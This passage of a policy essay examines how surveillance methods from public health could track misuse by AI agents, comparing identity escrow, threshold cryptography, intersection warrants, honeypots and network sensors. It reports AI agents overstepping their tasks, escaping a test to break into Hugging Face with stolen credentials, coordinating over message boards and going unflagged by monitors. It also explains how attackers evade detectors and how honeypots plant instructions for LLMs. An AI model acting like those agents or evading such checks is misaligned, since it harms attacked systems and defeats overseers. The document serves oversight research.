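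Their own example shows how misleading raw counts can be. They searched a public database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase must come from three entries that each summarise many cases, one of which is based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A company's decision to publish a figure can therefore look like a sharp rise in harm.

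*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared press reports about self-driving cars with the collision reports that California requires. It used each source separately to sort periods into phases, such as rare or rapidly expanding. The two sources agreed hardly more often than they would by chance, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Experts who read the same press data found turning points that the statistics had missed. These results favour using compulsory counts rather than press reports and having people interpret the counts.

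*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) compares tools that track a model's overall performance to disease surveillance. It compares its own proposal, which judges single outputs, to doctors using population data to treat one patient. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that AI has no widely adopted system for counting near misses, and that a more sensitive system would burden staff with more alerts. A near-miss system would count events like OpenAI's containment alerts before the Hugging Face break-in.

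### Sentinel agents and simulated outbreaks

A sentinel site is a clinic or hospital that reports in more detail than others. For agents, the closest existing work is *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026), which treats a group of agents like people in a long-term health study. The paper argues that rates can't be calculated from incident reports without knowing how many agents could have had an incident. Jiang and Colditz gave 200 agents, built on nine models, the same 18 tasks and recorded every action. In 18% of tasks, an agent went beyond its assignment, for example by searching the system or trying something that was blocked. This share hardly changed as the agents did more work.

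If a provider repeated such a study with every new model, a jump in the rate would give early warning about the model without involving any customer. The warning would be fairly coarse. Only 72 of the 200 agents overstepped at all, in about half of their tasks on average, so a second group of 200 would have to overstep in at least 25% of tasks before the rise stood out under the three-standard-deviation rule. Jiang and Colditz also caution that their simulated workplace doesn't show how deployed agents behave.

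Sentinel sites often miss outbreaks that occur elsewhere. The Solomon Islands' surveillance system relies on ten health facilities, and *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* found that it detected 11.8% of simulated outbreaks that caused a small increase in patients and 40.5% of those that caused a very large one. In one rural area of England, the data covered only 7% of out-of-hours doctors' visits, and counting those visits detected 5% of small water outbreaks. Colón-González and colleagues estimate that full coverage would raise this to 93%. A count of agents that leaves out a few providers could miss problems in a similar way.

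Epidemiologists' methods for testing warning systems may be the most useful part of disease surveillance to copy. They measure the share of outbreaks a system detects, how quickly it detects them, how often it raises false alarms and how small an outbreak it can find. A provider could run the same tests by adding simulated attacks to last year's real counts, starting the attack in a different week each time. That would replace assumptions, such as probing sessions coming in batches of 50, with measurements.

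### Where agents differ from germs

A virus may mutate by chance until a sewage test no longer detects it, but an attacker can evade detection on purpose by reading about the warning system, avoiding the companies that serve as sentinels and making each session look harmless. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, suggests that people who study groups of AI agents could learn from work on antibiotic resistance and on counter-insurgency. Counter-insurgency is the better comparison for an operator who hides on purpose.

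Laboratory tests are also far more specific than classifiers. A test for polio looks for a stretch of genetic code that almost nothing else in the sewage has. Nothing that distinctive separates an agent's attack from an authorised security test. A count of agents as sensitive as the Californian sewage tests, at 1.4 per 100,000, would detect 28 probing sessions among the two million in an ordinary week. But the roughly 2,000 false flags that the earlier classifier produces in such a week would hide them.

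A suspected attack by an AI agent is harder to confirm than a suspected case of disease. A laboratory test on a patient with a cough adds a new kind of evidence, while a second AI model only rereads the same transcript. The logs of the system under attack would be better evidence, but the AI provider usually doesn't have them.

Wastewater testing can track a virus without anyone reading medical records. Testers don't ask people for consent, but each sample mixes waste from thousands of people before anyone examines it. With provider telemetry, a program reads each operator's sessions before combining the results. Operators can also avoid being counted by running a model on their own machines, while infected people can't opt out of shedding a virus.

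Finally, a single agent can do great harm, whereas an outbreak needs many infections. The surge across 600 operators resembles a flu epidemic, and one operator with a thousand agents resembles a contaminated water supply. A single grave act is more like a poisoning, or an anthrax attack, since one attacker can release anthrax and it hardly ever passes from person to person. Surveillance can still help with anthrax because victims take days to fall ill and doctors can treat them in the meantime. A break-in that takes minutes leaves no time to respond, unless the stolen data or access does its damage later.

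Some dangers do spread among agents. Chassang argues that ideas spread from agent to agent in the Hugging Face attack, as some agents used message boards to persuade others to join them. Counting those messages would have worked much like counting infections.

### What agents shed

For AI agents, the equivalent of wastewater would be the traces they leave on services that many operators share, such as public message boards, software package registries and domain name servers. The people who run these services can count the traces without reading whole sessions. Agents running on their owners' machines also leave traces if they go online.

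In *Import AI 472*, Clark (September 2026) reported that researchers had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a German message board. The agents, which said they were from OpenAI, were using the board to communicate during a task that involved retrieving information online. In both this case and that of the urlquery.net scans that Cable and colleagues examined, outsiders found the traces without help from the company whose agents had apparently left them, but they weren't counting such traces regularly.

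The best places to count would be those where agents normally leave no trace. Countries without polio treat one positive sample as an alarm, while flu testers have to judge whether the concentration of virus is unusually high. In the same way, a single trace of an agent would be a warning on a message board that normally has none. A name server is more like the flu case because it answers millions of harmless requests from people and agents. Picking out the dangerous requests would take a marker as distinctive as a viral gene, such as a technical fingerprint. Traps for agents, which *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* proposes as an early-warning system, work more like sentinel sites because the agent has to come to them.

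These traces are less anonymous than a city's pooled sewage. A message board or name server often records the internet address behind each request, which can lead to a household as surely as a sample from a single building's drain. To match the anonymity of a sample from a city's treatment works, the service would have to add up the requests and discard the addresses before anyone saw the count. The count can also miss agents, since an agent can avoid a particular service, and one that breaks into a system directly may never use any service that counts requests.

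## From an alarm to a particular agent

An official who learns that probing sessions doubled last week doesn't know whose agents are responsible, which systems they are attacking or how much time is left. Escalation is the step from such an alarm to particular accounts. Public health agencies take a similar step when they go from testing a city's sewage to tracing a patient's contacts. Several designs would let officials escalate this way with AI agents while keeping identities sealed the rest of the time.

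### What a response needs

A full response requires knowing which accounts to suspend and which systems are under attack, so that their owners can defend them. It also requires enough time to act, and there may be very little. According to OpenAI, its agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours, on a weekend.

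Defending a system often doesn't require knowing who attacked it. Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials before it knew whose agents they were.

The table shows what could be done in each of the five cases.

| Case | Response without a name | What a name adds |
|---|---|---|
| Surge across 600 operators | Fix the flaw that the technique exploits, or tighten the model for everyone | Little, except for later prosecutions |
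| One operator with 1,000 agents | Limit how many agents any account can start | The provider can suspend one account and leave everyone else alone |
| Single grave act | The victim closes the hole and replaces its credentials | Police can pursue the attacker and stop the next attack |
| Project split over 40 accounts | Hardly any, since the pieces look like ordinary work | The provider can connect the accounts and suspend them |
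| Agent on its owner's machine | Victims fix their systems | Police can find the machine |

Identifying individual agents matters least when a surge is broad, which is also when anonymous counts are best at detecting it. But restricting a model for everyone also hinders legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack.

A fix may also not last long. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the package store that its agents had taken over and blocked the routes they had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight on 8 July. When an attacker keeps looking for new flaws, someone eventually has to stop the agents themselves.

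Even then, the responder may need to identify only a category of agents. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the whole cybersecurity test from running, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down every workload using that family of research models. It didn't have to work out which of the 700 agents had done what. Shutting down a whole category also avoids the difficulty Chan and colleagues raise about agents that start other agents, at least when one company runs them all.

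### Links that only the provider holds

In the simplest design, the provider keeps a private table linking each flagged session to an account and releases only totals. If a total rises, a regulator asks the provider to investigate that category. The provider looks up the accounts behind the rise, reads their sessions and suspends the dangerous accounts. Anthropic's safety runs of Clio already link clusters to accounts in this way.

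The lookup takes seconds, so the delay depends mostly on how quickly staff can judge what they find. The provider can suspend an account without knowing the customer's real name. If police need the name, they can demand whatever records the provider has. US law also lets providers hand over customer records without a court order in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, though a break-in at a software company might not qualify.

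The provider is the party most able to abuse this design. Its staff could look up customers out of curiosity, and the company could use the table for commercial purposes. It could also ignore an alarm, which is tempting if the activity comes from a large customer or from its own tests. A regulator who sees only totals can't tell whether the provider investigated carefully or neglected to, without inspecting the provider's records.

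The table also covers only one company's customers, so no provider can look up all the accounts of a project split over several providers.

### Identity escrow

Identity escrow gives the link between an agent and its owner to a neutral party, who discloses it only under agreed conditions. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design of this kind that came out of a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. It works roughly like this:

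1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to its principal, the person or company legally responsible for it.
2. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, a code that doesn't reveal the principal. "Pairwise" normally means that the agent shows a different code to each party, so a bank and a shop can't match their records.
3. The other party decides how much to check. It can ignore the code, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry about the agent's model, powers and principal.
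4. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data, including the link between code and principal. It discloses them, in whole or in part, only through due process of law and only if the agent has caused harm.

Hadfield and colleagues compare the code to a licence plate. They set no time limit for opening the escrow. A court might act within hours in an emergency, but an order that took three days would have arrived after the agents had finished attacking Hugging Face. Escrow is therefore better suited to attributing an attack than to stopping one.

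A dishonest escrow holder, or a thief who broke into its records, could look up anyone. To reduce this risk, the holder could encrypt the records and split the key between itself, a court and a civil-liberties group, but opening a record would then mean waiting for the slowest of the three. Hadfield and colleagues recognise that centralised registries could expose sensitive information, and want clear rules about who may use the data and for what.

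Escrow can also lead to the wrong person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that real users had accidentally exposed online, including 14 that one agent found in a public data set. If agents can steal identity codes as easily, the escrow holder will name the victim of the theft.

Besides escrow, Hadfield and colleagues want AI companies to publish regular "model deployment cards", which could include aggregate figures on misuse, escape attempts and collusion between agents. They suggest publishing the cards after each financial quarter, so the escape attempts in July would have appeared in October at the earliest.

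### Records that open at a threshold

Cryptography can also enforce the condition for opening a record, so that no official has to decide. *STAR* (Davidson et al., 2021) describes a system, developed largely at the browser company Brave, in which a server can read a report only after a minimum number of participants have sent the same one. Each report can carry extra data, such as an account number, which then becomes readable too. If 40 accounts shared a technical fingerprint, STAR could therefore show which accounts they were, as well as how many.

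Suppose three AI providers use STAR to look for fingerprints that several accounts share, with a threshold of three:

1. For each flagged account, the provider sends the fingerprint in disguised form to a randomness server. This server combines it with a secret key without learning what the fingerprint is. The same fingerprint always gives the same result.
2. The provider uses the result to derive a secret number, an encryption key and a tag. It encrypts the fingerprint and the account number with the key.
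3. It also derives a curve that starts at the secret number, and picks a random point on it. If the secret number is 7, the curve might be 7 + 2x + 3x², with points such as (1, 12), (2, 23) and (4, 63).
4. The provider sends the encrypted report, the tag and the point to an aggregation server, which groups reports with the same tag.

With two points, the server can't work out the secret number, because a curve of this type can pass through both from any starting value. With a third point, only one curve fits, so the server can find the secret number, 7, derive the key and read all three reports. Real systems use much larger numbers.

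The computation is fast. Davidson and colleagues processed a million reports in about 20 seconds. The delay comes from the length of the reporting period, because each participant sends one report per period, and from the time it takes to reach the threshold.

The randomness server and the aggregation server must not collude. If they did, they could compute the tag for any fingerprint they suspected and see whether anyone had reported it. The aggregation server can also see how many reports share a tag, even if it can't open them. It could open a genuine report by guessing its fingerprint and sending 29 fake reports that match. Davidson and colleagues consider such attacks unavoidable in any system that relies on a minimum group size, though their design limits the time available to carry them out.

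With a threshold of 30 accounts, STAR, like Poplar1, would expose the split project if all 40 accounts had the same fingerprint. It would not expose an isolated serious act or an operator running a thousand agents on one account. In the broad surge, it could open the records of all 600 operators, including any who were testing systems with permission.

Apple planned a system that applied the threshold to each account separately. In August 2021, it announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each photo. Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches, and a person would check those matches before Apple reported the user. Critics argued that governments would demand additions to the list, such as political images. Apple said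 it would refuse, but it postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

For AI agents, a threshold of 30 flagged sessions per account would expose the operator with a thousand agents after about 32 probing sessions, if the classifier recognises 95% of them. The single grave act would stay sealed, and so would the project split across 40 accounts, since each account runs only about five sessions. Large customers would have less protection than small ones. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, an account with 50 sessions a week gets a false flag about once in 20 weeks, but one with 50,000 gets about 50 a week and will almost certainly cross the threshold. The provider could instead set the threshold as a percentage of each account's sessions, but then an attacker could hide probing sessions among harmless ones.

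Like sealed labelling, a per-account threshold adds little where the provider can already read the sessions.

### Warrants that disclose only the overlap

Investigators sometimes know several places where a suspect was, but not who the suspect is. After a series of bank robberies in Arizona and Colorado in 2009 and 2010, the FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near the banks, and looked for numbers that appeared at every robbery. It caught the robbers, but nearly all the numbers it received belonged to innocent people.

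Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, propose a way to find the overlap without seeing the rest. According to Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals*, a court, the FBI and a legislative body would each hold one key. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, explain the steps:

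1. A repository stores the phone numbers under three layers of encryption, one for each agency. This encryption is random, so the same number looks different each time and nobody can match records.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer and adds a new one with a temporary key. The new encryption isn't random, so the same number always looks the same.
3. After all three have done this, the agencies can see which encrypted numbers appear in every list, but not the numbers themselves.
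4. If the overlap is much larger than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the result. Otherwise, the agencies together decrypt only the numbers in the overlap.

The 2014 version took almost two hours for 150,000 records, and the 2016 version took 10.5 minutes. Getting the warrant and collecting the records would probably take much longer.

Investigators could use the same method if an unknown agent attacked a power company, a hospital and a bank. AI providers would submit encrypted lists of the accounts whose agents had contacted each victim. Suppose there are ten million accounts, and 50,000 of them contact each victim for ordinary reasons. If these contacts are independent, about 250 innocent accounts will have contacted two particular victims, but only one or two will have contacted all three. An innocent agent that routinely visits many websites could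 still match all three lists.

This method doesn't help with a single act, because one list has nothing to overlap with. It also fails if the attacker uses a different account for each victim, unless the lists include something the accounts have in common, such as a payment card.

Segal and colleagues also describe contact chaining, which starts from a known suspect and collects encrypted records of the people the suspect has called, the people they have called, and so on. If everyone has 30 contacts, three steps reach 27,000 people, and agencies would decrypt only the records of those who also appear in another list. A popular pizza place can connect a suspect with half the town, and a widely used software repository would have the same effect among agents.

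If all the key holders conspired, they could read everything. They could also misuse the lists without breaking the encryption, for example by comparing a list of journalists with a list of people who attended a protest. The legal basis in the United States is uncertain. Jenner & Block (2026), the law firm that won the case, reports that in June the Supreme Court held that accessing a person's location data in the cloud is a search that requires a warrant. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in Mississippi held that no warrant for all the phones near a tower can be constitutional. Supporters of intersection warrants can argue that the government never sees innocent people's records. But the government still collects those records in encrypted form, and a court might object to that.

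### Is sealed identity still identity?

Opponents of agent identity can fairly object that these designs still keep names that can be linked to the statistics. Unlike Estonia's voluntary code, an escrow meant to catch attackers has to be compulsory and cover every agent. That would make it a stricter identity scheme than the one it was supposed to replace, even if the names were harder to read.

The usual reply is that liberty is endangered by routine access to records rather than by their existence. Phone companies have long known whom their customers call, and the danger grows when officials can get those records in bulk. Quartz reports that American investigators made more than 9,000 requests for cell-tower data in 2012, many without a warrant. If records are opened rarely, and only when independent bodies agree, someone who sends an agent to look up an illness has little to fear. Segal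 and colleagues add that any process that uses private information about people who aren't suspects should be public, even if the targets of a particular investigation stay secret.

Critics answer that access tends to widen once the records exist. A law that allows disclosure after an attack on a power company can later be extended to protests, without the government having to build anything new. The security consultant Eleanor Saitta criticised the 2014 proposal on similar grounds, arguing that governments should limit their access outright instead of relying on cryptography that someone may eventually break. Bryan Ford, who co-wrote it, replied that large collections of data are here to stay. That is a good argument for protecting data that companies already hold, but a weaker one for creating a new register.

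The designs differ in how much a later change could expose old records. If a government relaxes the conditions for opening an escrow, it can open every record the escrow still holds. With intersection warrants, it can search old records for new purposes as long as the repository keeps them and the agencies keep their keys. With STAR, each report depends on the threshold in force when the provider sent it, so lowering the threshold from 30 to 3 would affect only new reports. Deleting records after, say, 30 days would limit the damage in all three designs, but it would also limit investigations.

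The objection is convincing against compulsory escrow, but much less so against links held by the provider. Providers already need accounts to bill and suspend customers, and they don't have to verify legal names. Someone who accepts the objection can still support combining anonymous totals with provider-held links, though attackers who spread their work over several providers will be harder to find.

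### What delayed the response to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had the logs of its own agents throughout the Hugging Face attack, so no seal or court order prevented it from reading them. When staff let the test continue on 27 June, they had already traced the suspicious scanning to the test and seen that the agents were exchanging messages through the package store, so they knew which agents to stop.

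Even after responders discovered the takeover of the store on 5 July, the incident response leaders didn't realise that the message board existed or what it meant. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test. The delay before the attack came from people who misjudged what they saw or didn't pass it on, and an identity code would not have changed that.

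After the attack, the lack of a link between the two companies did cause a delay, because each held only part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had come across the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. The companies made the connection within a day of comparing evidence.

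They could probably have done this earlier without any agent identities. Hugging Face could have sent AI providers an encrypted list of the stolen credentials, and each provider could have checked it against its own logs. The agents had been posting such credentials on their message board since 11 July. If Hugging Face had sent the list on 16 July, when it disclosed the attack, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems on 19 July. Axios reports that agents were able to read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

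An identity code attached to the agents' requests would have been less reliable. The agents sent much of their traffic through other companies' services, including one that takes screenshots of web pages, and Hugging Face would often have seen only the service's request.

OpenAI has since changed who decides and how quickly. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. More than two days passed between the agents' first messages on their new board and the break-in, so even a response several hours late would have come in time. But if work is paused whenever staff are unsure, false alarms will interrupt legitimate work.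 A company with too many false alarms will be tempted to make its monitors less sensitive, and a regulator who receives only totals may mistake the resulting drop in alerts for an improvement in safety.

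## Agents that no provider reports on

A weekly total can also fall because dangerous users have moved to models that nobody reports on. Secure addition, added noise and sampled audits all require a provider that can read its customers' sessions. Some agents have no such provider, and others have one that no reporting scheme covers.

### Where the gaps are

| Where the agent runs | Who could count its sessions | Why they may go uncounted |
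|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model at a hosting company | The host | Reporting rules may cover only the companies that develop models |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | The operator | The cloud company sees how much computing the server uses, but doesn't normally read the sessions |
| Open-weight model on the owner's machine | The operator | Nobody else sees anything |
| Model run by a provider abroad | That provider | It answers to another country's laws |
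| A developer's own agent in training or testing | The developer | A count of customers' sessions leaves it out |

The gap is easiest to close for developers' own agents, because a known company holds all the logs. These agents also caused the most serious incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. A law could require developers to count them too, but its wording would matter. Chan and colleagues, for example, want visibility into "deployed" agents, meaning agents in use, even if only inside the organisation that built them. A company could argue that an agent under test isn't in use yet.

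Hosting companies are the next easiest to get reports from. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to run them. Together AI says it handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and Fireworks says it handles more than 40 trillion a day, so a few such companies could report on a large part of open-weight use if required to. Policy has so far concentrated on closed models, whose parameters stay with the developer. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risk covers some of these but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

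Providers abroad are harder to include. Chinese open models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Whether a telemetry scheme can count a model's sessions, however, depends on where the host is. An American scheme can count sessions with a Chinese model hosted by an American company, but it can't count sessions on the Chinese developer's own service unless the two countries agree to pool their counts.

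### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who leaves the big providers has to use a slightly weaker model. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag of open-weight models behind the big providers' models at four months since January 2026. That is a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's general capability index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

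The UK's AI Security Institute measured the lag on hacking skills in particular. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The institute used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.
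- On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

The simulated network had no defenders, so neither result shows how these models would do against a well-protected company. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

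Closed models have since improved sharply. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jumps it saw in two closed models in April. The Decoder reports that the two institutes later tested Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of this work.

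Even a model that is months behind the frontier can do damage. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Because open models lag behind closed ones, provider counts are useful even against attackers who will eventually leave the providers. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched the short-task results of a closed model released in February. If people had begun to misuse the closed model in a new way in March, providers could have counted the misuse about three months before anyone could do it with GLM-5.2 on a private server. Models small enough for home computers take longer to catch up, though Epoch AI found in 2025 that they matched the best systems within a year. Once people can run a capable enough model themselves, the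 technique can spread without appearing in any provider's count.

### How much activity goes unreported

Nobody knows what share of agents run where no provider can observe them. The closest figures cover all use of open-weight models. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic at OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many companies' models, and found that open-weight models handled about a third of tokens by late 2025. The share handled by Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a 2026 Mozilla report in which open-weight models account for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue.

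These shares probably overstate the gap, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare prices and may use open models more than other people do, and because all their requests went through a company that could have counted them. But OpenRouter can't see models that people run on their own machines, and leaving those out probably has the opposite effect.

Internet scans find some of the servers that could run unreported agents. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly accessible servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models. Nearly half offered tool use, which agents need. The total comes from 293 days of scanning, and home internet connections often change address, so one machine may be counted many times. A core of about 23,000 servers accounted for most of the activity. The scans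 also miss every server behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would put one. Exposed servers may be more useful to strangers, who can run their own agents on them for free.

### A falling count and a rising danger

In the ordinary week, providers report 1,800 probing sessions. Suppose the true total is 2,000, so the reports cover 90% of it. Suppose also that over the following year probing grows while attackers gradually move to models that nobody reports on.

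| Month | All probing sessions in a week | Share at reporting providers | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 70% | 1,680 |
| 6 | 2,900 | 55% | 1,595 |
| 9 | 3,500 | 40% | 1,400 |
| 12 | 4,200 | 30% | 1,260 |

The true number grows by a factor of 2.1, but the reported number falls by 30% because the providers' share shrinks by a factor of 3. In general, the reported number falls whenever the providers' share shrinks by a larger factor than the true number grows.

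Publishing the number of sessions examined would expose a large move to uncounted accounts, but this move is far too small to notice. If the providers had kept their 90% share, they would have counted 3,780 probing sessions in the last month instead of 1,260. The missing 2,520 are 0.13% of the two million sessions in an ordinary week.

If providers ban more accounts and the count drops, the bans may have stopped the attackers or only moved them to agents that no provider reports on. The total looks the same either way, so an official might take credit for the drop even if the attackers only moved.

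Attackers have several reasons to move to open-weight models. A provider can refuse their requests or suspend them, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Open-weight models are also cheaper. In AISI's simulated network attack, a long run cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Cost matters to legitimate customers too, and Mozilla names Microsoft and Uber among companies rethinking their reliance on paid, closed tools.

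But anyone who moves to an agent that no provider reports on gives up several months of progress. Attackers who need the strongest models therefore have to stay where providers can count them, and those who leave mostly use techniques that are already known. Publishing a total gives attackers little reason to leave, since it doesn't expose them. Bans do give them a reason, and so would a compulsory identity code, which could make the remaining count even less representative.

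### Decoy servers

Decoy servers, or honeypots, can record an attack whichever model the attacker uses, so they are one of the few ways to detect an agent running on its owner's machine. They also work without anyone's name, and although a decoy logs each visitor's internet address, its operator can choose to publish only counts.

Most attacks on decoys come from simple scripts, so the difficulty is to recognise the AI agents among them. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built a decoy for this purpose, called LLM Agent Honeypot:

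1. The decoy imitates a badly protected server and lets attackers log in.
2. The text that the server sends back contains instructions addressed to a language model. A script ignores them, but an agent may obey.
3. A person could obey too, so the decoy measures how long each answer takes. A model usually replies within a couple of seconds, and a person needs longer.

A trial of about three months around the end of 2024 recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight appeared to come from AI agents. Agents have become far more common since then, so the count is a poor guide to how common they are now. But the trial does show how accurate a test for agents has to be. If the test had mistaken just one scripted attempt in a million for an agent, it would have produced about eight false detections, as many as the number of agents it found.

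The test also becomes less reliable as developers train their models to ignore instructions hidden in the text they read, because an agent that ignores them looks like a script. The recorded number of agents could therefore fall while the real number rises, which is the same error that decoys are supposed to correct in the providers' counts.

Decoys catch attackers who try many targets. In the broad surge, 600 operators would probably hit some decoys. An agent sent to break into one hospital would never encounter a decoy unless the hospital had placed one inside its own network. A capable agent may also recognise a decoy and leave.

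### Network sensors

Passive sensors record traffic without answering it. The University of California, San Diego, runs a large one, called a network telescope, that monitors about 12 million unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so almost all the traffic they receive comes from scans, attacks or errors.

The telescope's addresses make up about one in 340 of all addresses in IPv4, the older address system. An agent that tries 1,000 addresses at random has a 95% chance of hitting the telescope at least once, compared with about 25% for 100 addresses and 0.3% for one. An agent that works from a list of real targets will never hit it. IPv6, the newer system, has too many addresses to try at random, so a telescope there detects little.

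Because the sensor doesn't reply to visitors, it records only their first contact and can't test whether a language model is making it. It can show that scanning for a particular flaw has doubled, but not whether AI agents are responsible. Grouping visitors by technical fingerprint, as GreyNoise did, can reveal that many addresses are part of one operation, though an attacker can vary the details that make up the fingerprint.

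### Websites, registries and cloud companies

Websites can count the agents that visit them. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers attached to agents' requests, which need not lead back to a person, could be used to compile summary statistics on how much agents operate in high-risk settings. Website counts cover agents built on every kind of model, but they depend on honest labels. False labels can make the counts too low or too high. In the two traffic surges that Cequence reported, the telecom carrier's real agents posed as ordinary browsers, and the marketplace's supposed agents were password thieves.

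Software registries publish download counts for programs and models without naming who downloaded them. Since people who run models themselves usually have to download them, these counts include operators that no provider sees. A registry could raise an alarm if downloads of a tool for automated attacks, or of a model with its safeguards removed, suddenly jumped. About 200 models account for half of all downloads at Hugging Face, according to the Open Source Initiative, so staff could check the most popular ones by hand. But download counts are a poor measure of use. A company whose test system fetches a model 50 times a day adds more than 18,000 downloads a year, while an attacker who downloads it once and runs 1,000 agents adds one. The counts also miss copies that people share privately.

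Cloud companies can measure how much computing their customers use. Chan and colleagues argue that large deployments are noticeable because they consume so many resources, and that a cloud company that finds one could ask the customer for proof of monitoring. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026) proposes a shared machine costing $80,000 to $250,000 that would serve 50 to 200 users at once. If an agent needs as much computing as a user, a deployment of 1,000 agents working at the same time would take 5 to 20 of these machines.

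A cloud company would notice a new customer of that size, but a bank launching a chatbot would look the same. The measure can't detect a single agent committing a grave act, because one agent needs only a fraction of one machine. It also misses people who own their hardware, and it reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Reporting only total computing hours would be much less intrusive than keeping a record for each customer.

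Programs that run open-weight models could also report on themselves. Vinjam and Narukulla propose this for ordinary maintenance data, such as speed and popular topics. Each machine sorts its queries into topics, then sometimes reports the true topic and otherwise reports a random other one, so no single report is reliable. With ten topics and ε = 1, it reports the true topic 23% of the time. If a million machines each send one report, a rise in one topic must involve about 5,700 of them to exceed three standard deviations. Vinjam and Narukulla are independent researchers and haven't tested the proposal at scale. It isn't designed to find misuse, and an attacker could switch the reporting off.

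### Estimating the share that providers miss

Decoys can also measure how much the providers' counts leave out. Each time an agent attacks a decoy, the decoy's owner records the time and method. The owner sends these records to the providers, which search their logs for agents that contacted the decoy's address at those times. The providers report only how many attacks they could match.

Suppose decoys record 210 attacks by agents in the last month of the example, and providers can match 63 of them, or about 30%. Dividing the reported count of 1,260 by 0.3 gives 4,200, the true number in the example. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3,500 to 5,300, but even the low end is far above the 2,000 sessions at the start. An official who saw the matched share fall from 90% to 30% would know not to trust the falling reported total.

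This assumes that decoys attract self-hosted agents as often as they attract agents at providers. If attackers with their own machines are more careful and avoid decoys, providers will match too large a share of the attacks, and the estimate will be too low. If they are less careful, the estimate will be too high. The calculation also needs a reliable way to tell AI agents from scripts, because scripts match no provider's logs and would make the providers' share look smaller than it is. The result covers only the kinds of attack that decoys record. It does not cover someone who uses a private model to plan a biological weapon, because that work may never involve another computer.

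### Refusing agents without identity

A self-hosted agent can ignore an identity mandate just as it can ignore a telemetry requirement. But identifiers, unlike aggregate statistics, let a service refuse to deal with agents that don't identify themselves. Chan and colleagues propose that banks, for instance, could restrict access for agents that carry no identifier from a trusted provider. The rule would affect an agent on a private machine whenever it needed somebody else's service.

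Refusing unidentified agents should work well for transactions. An agent needs the other side's cooperation to open a bank account, rent servers or order laboratory materials. Honest operators would also have a reason to comply, because official channels built for agents are usually easier to use than a website meant for people. Once honest agents have identified themselves, the remaining unidentified traffic is smaller and easier to study.

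Identity checks work much less well against break-ins, because an intruder doesn't ask for service. An agent that exploits a flaw in a hospital's server gets in before anything checks its identity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, so a system that accepted those credentials would have had no reason to refuse the agents.

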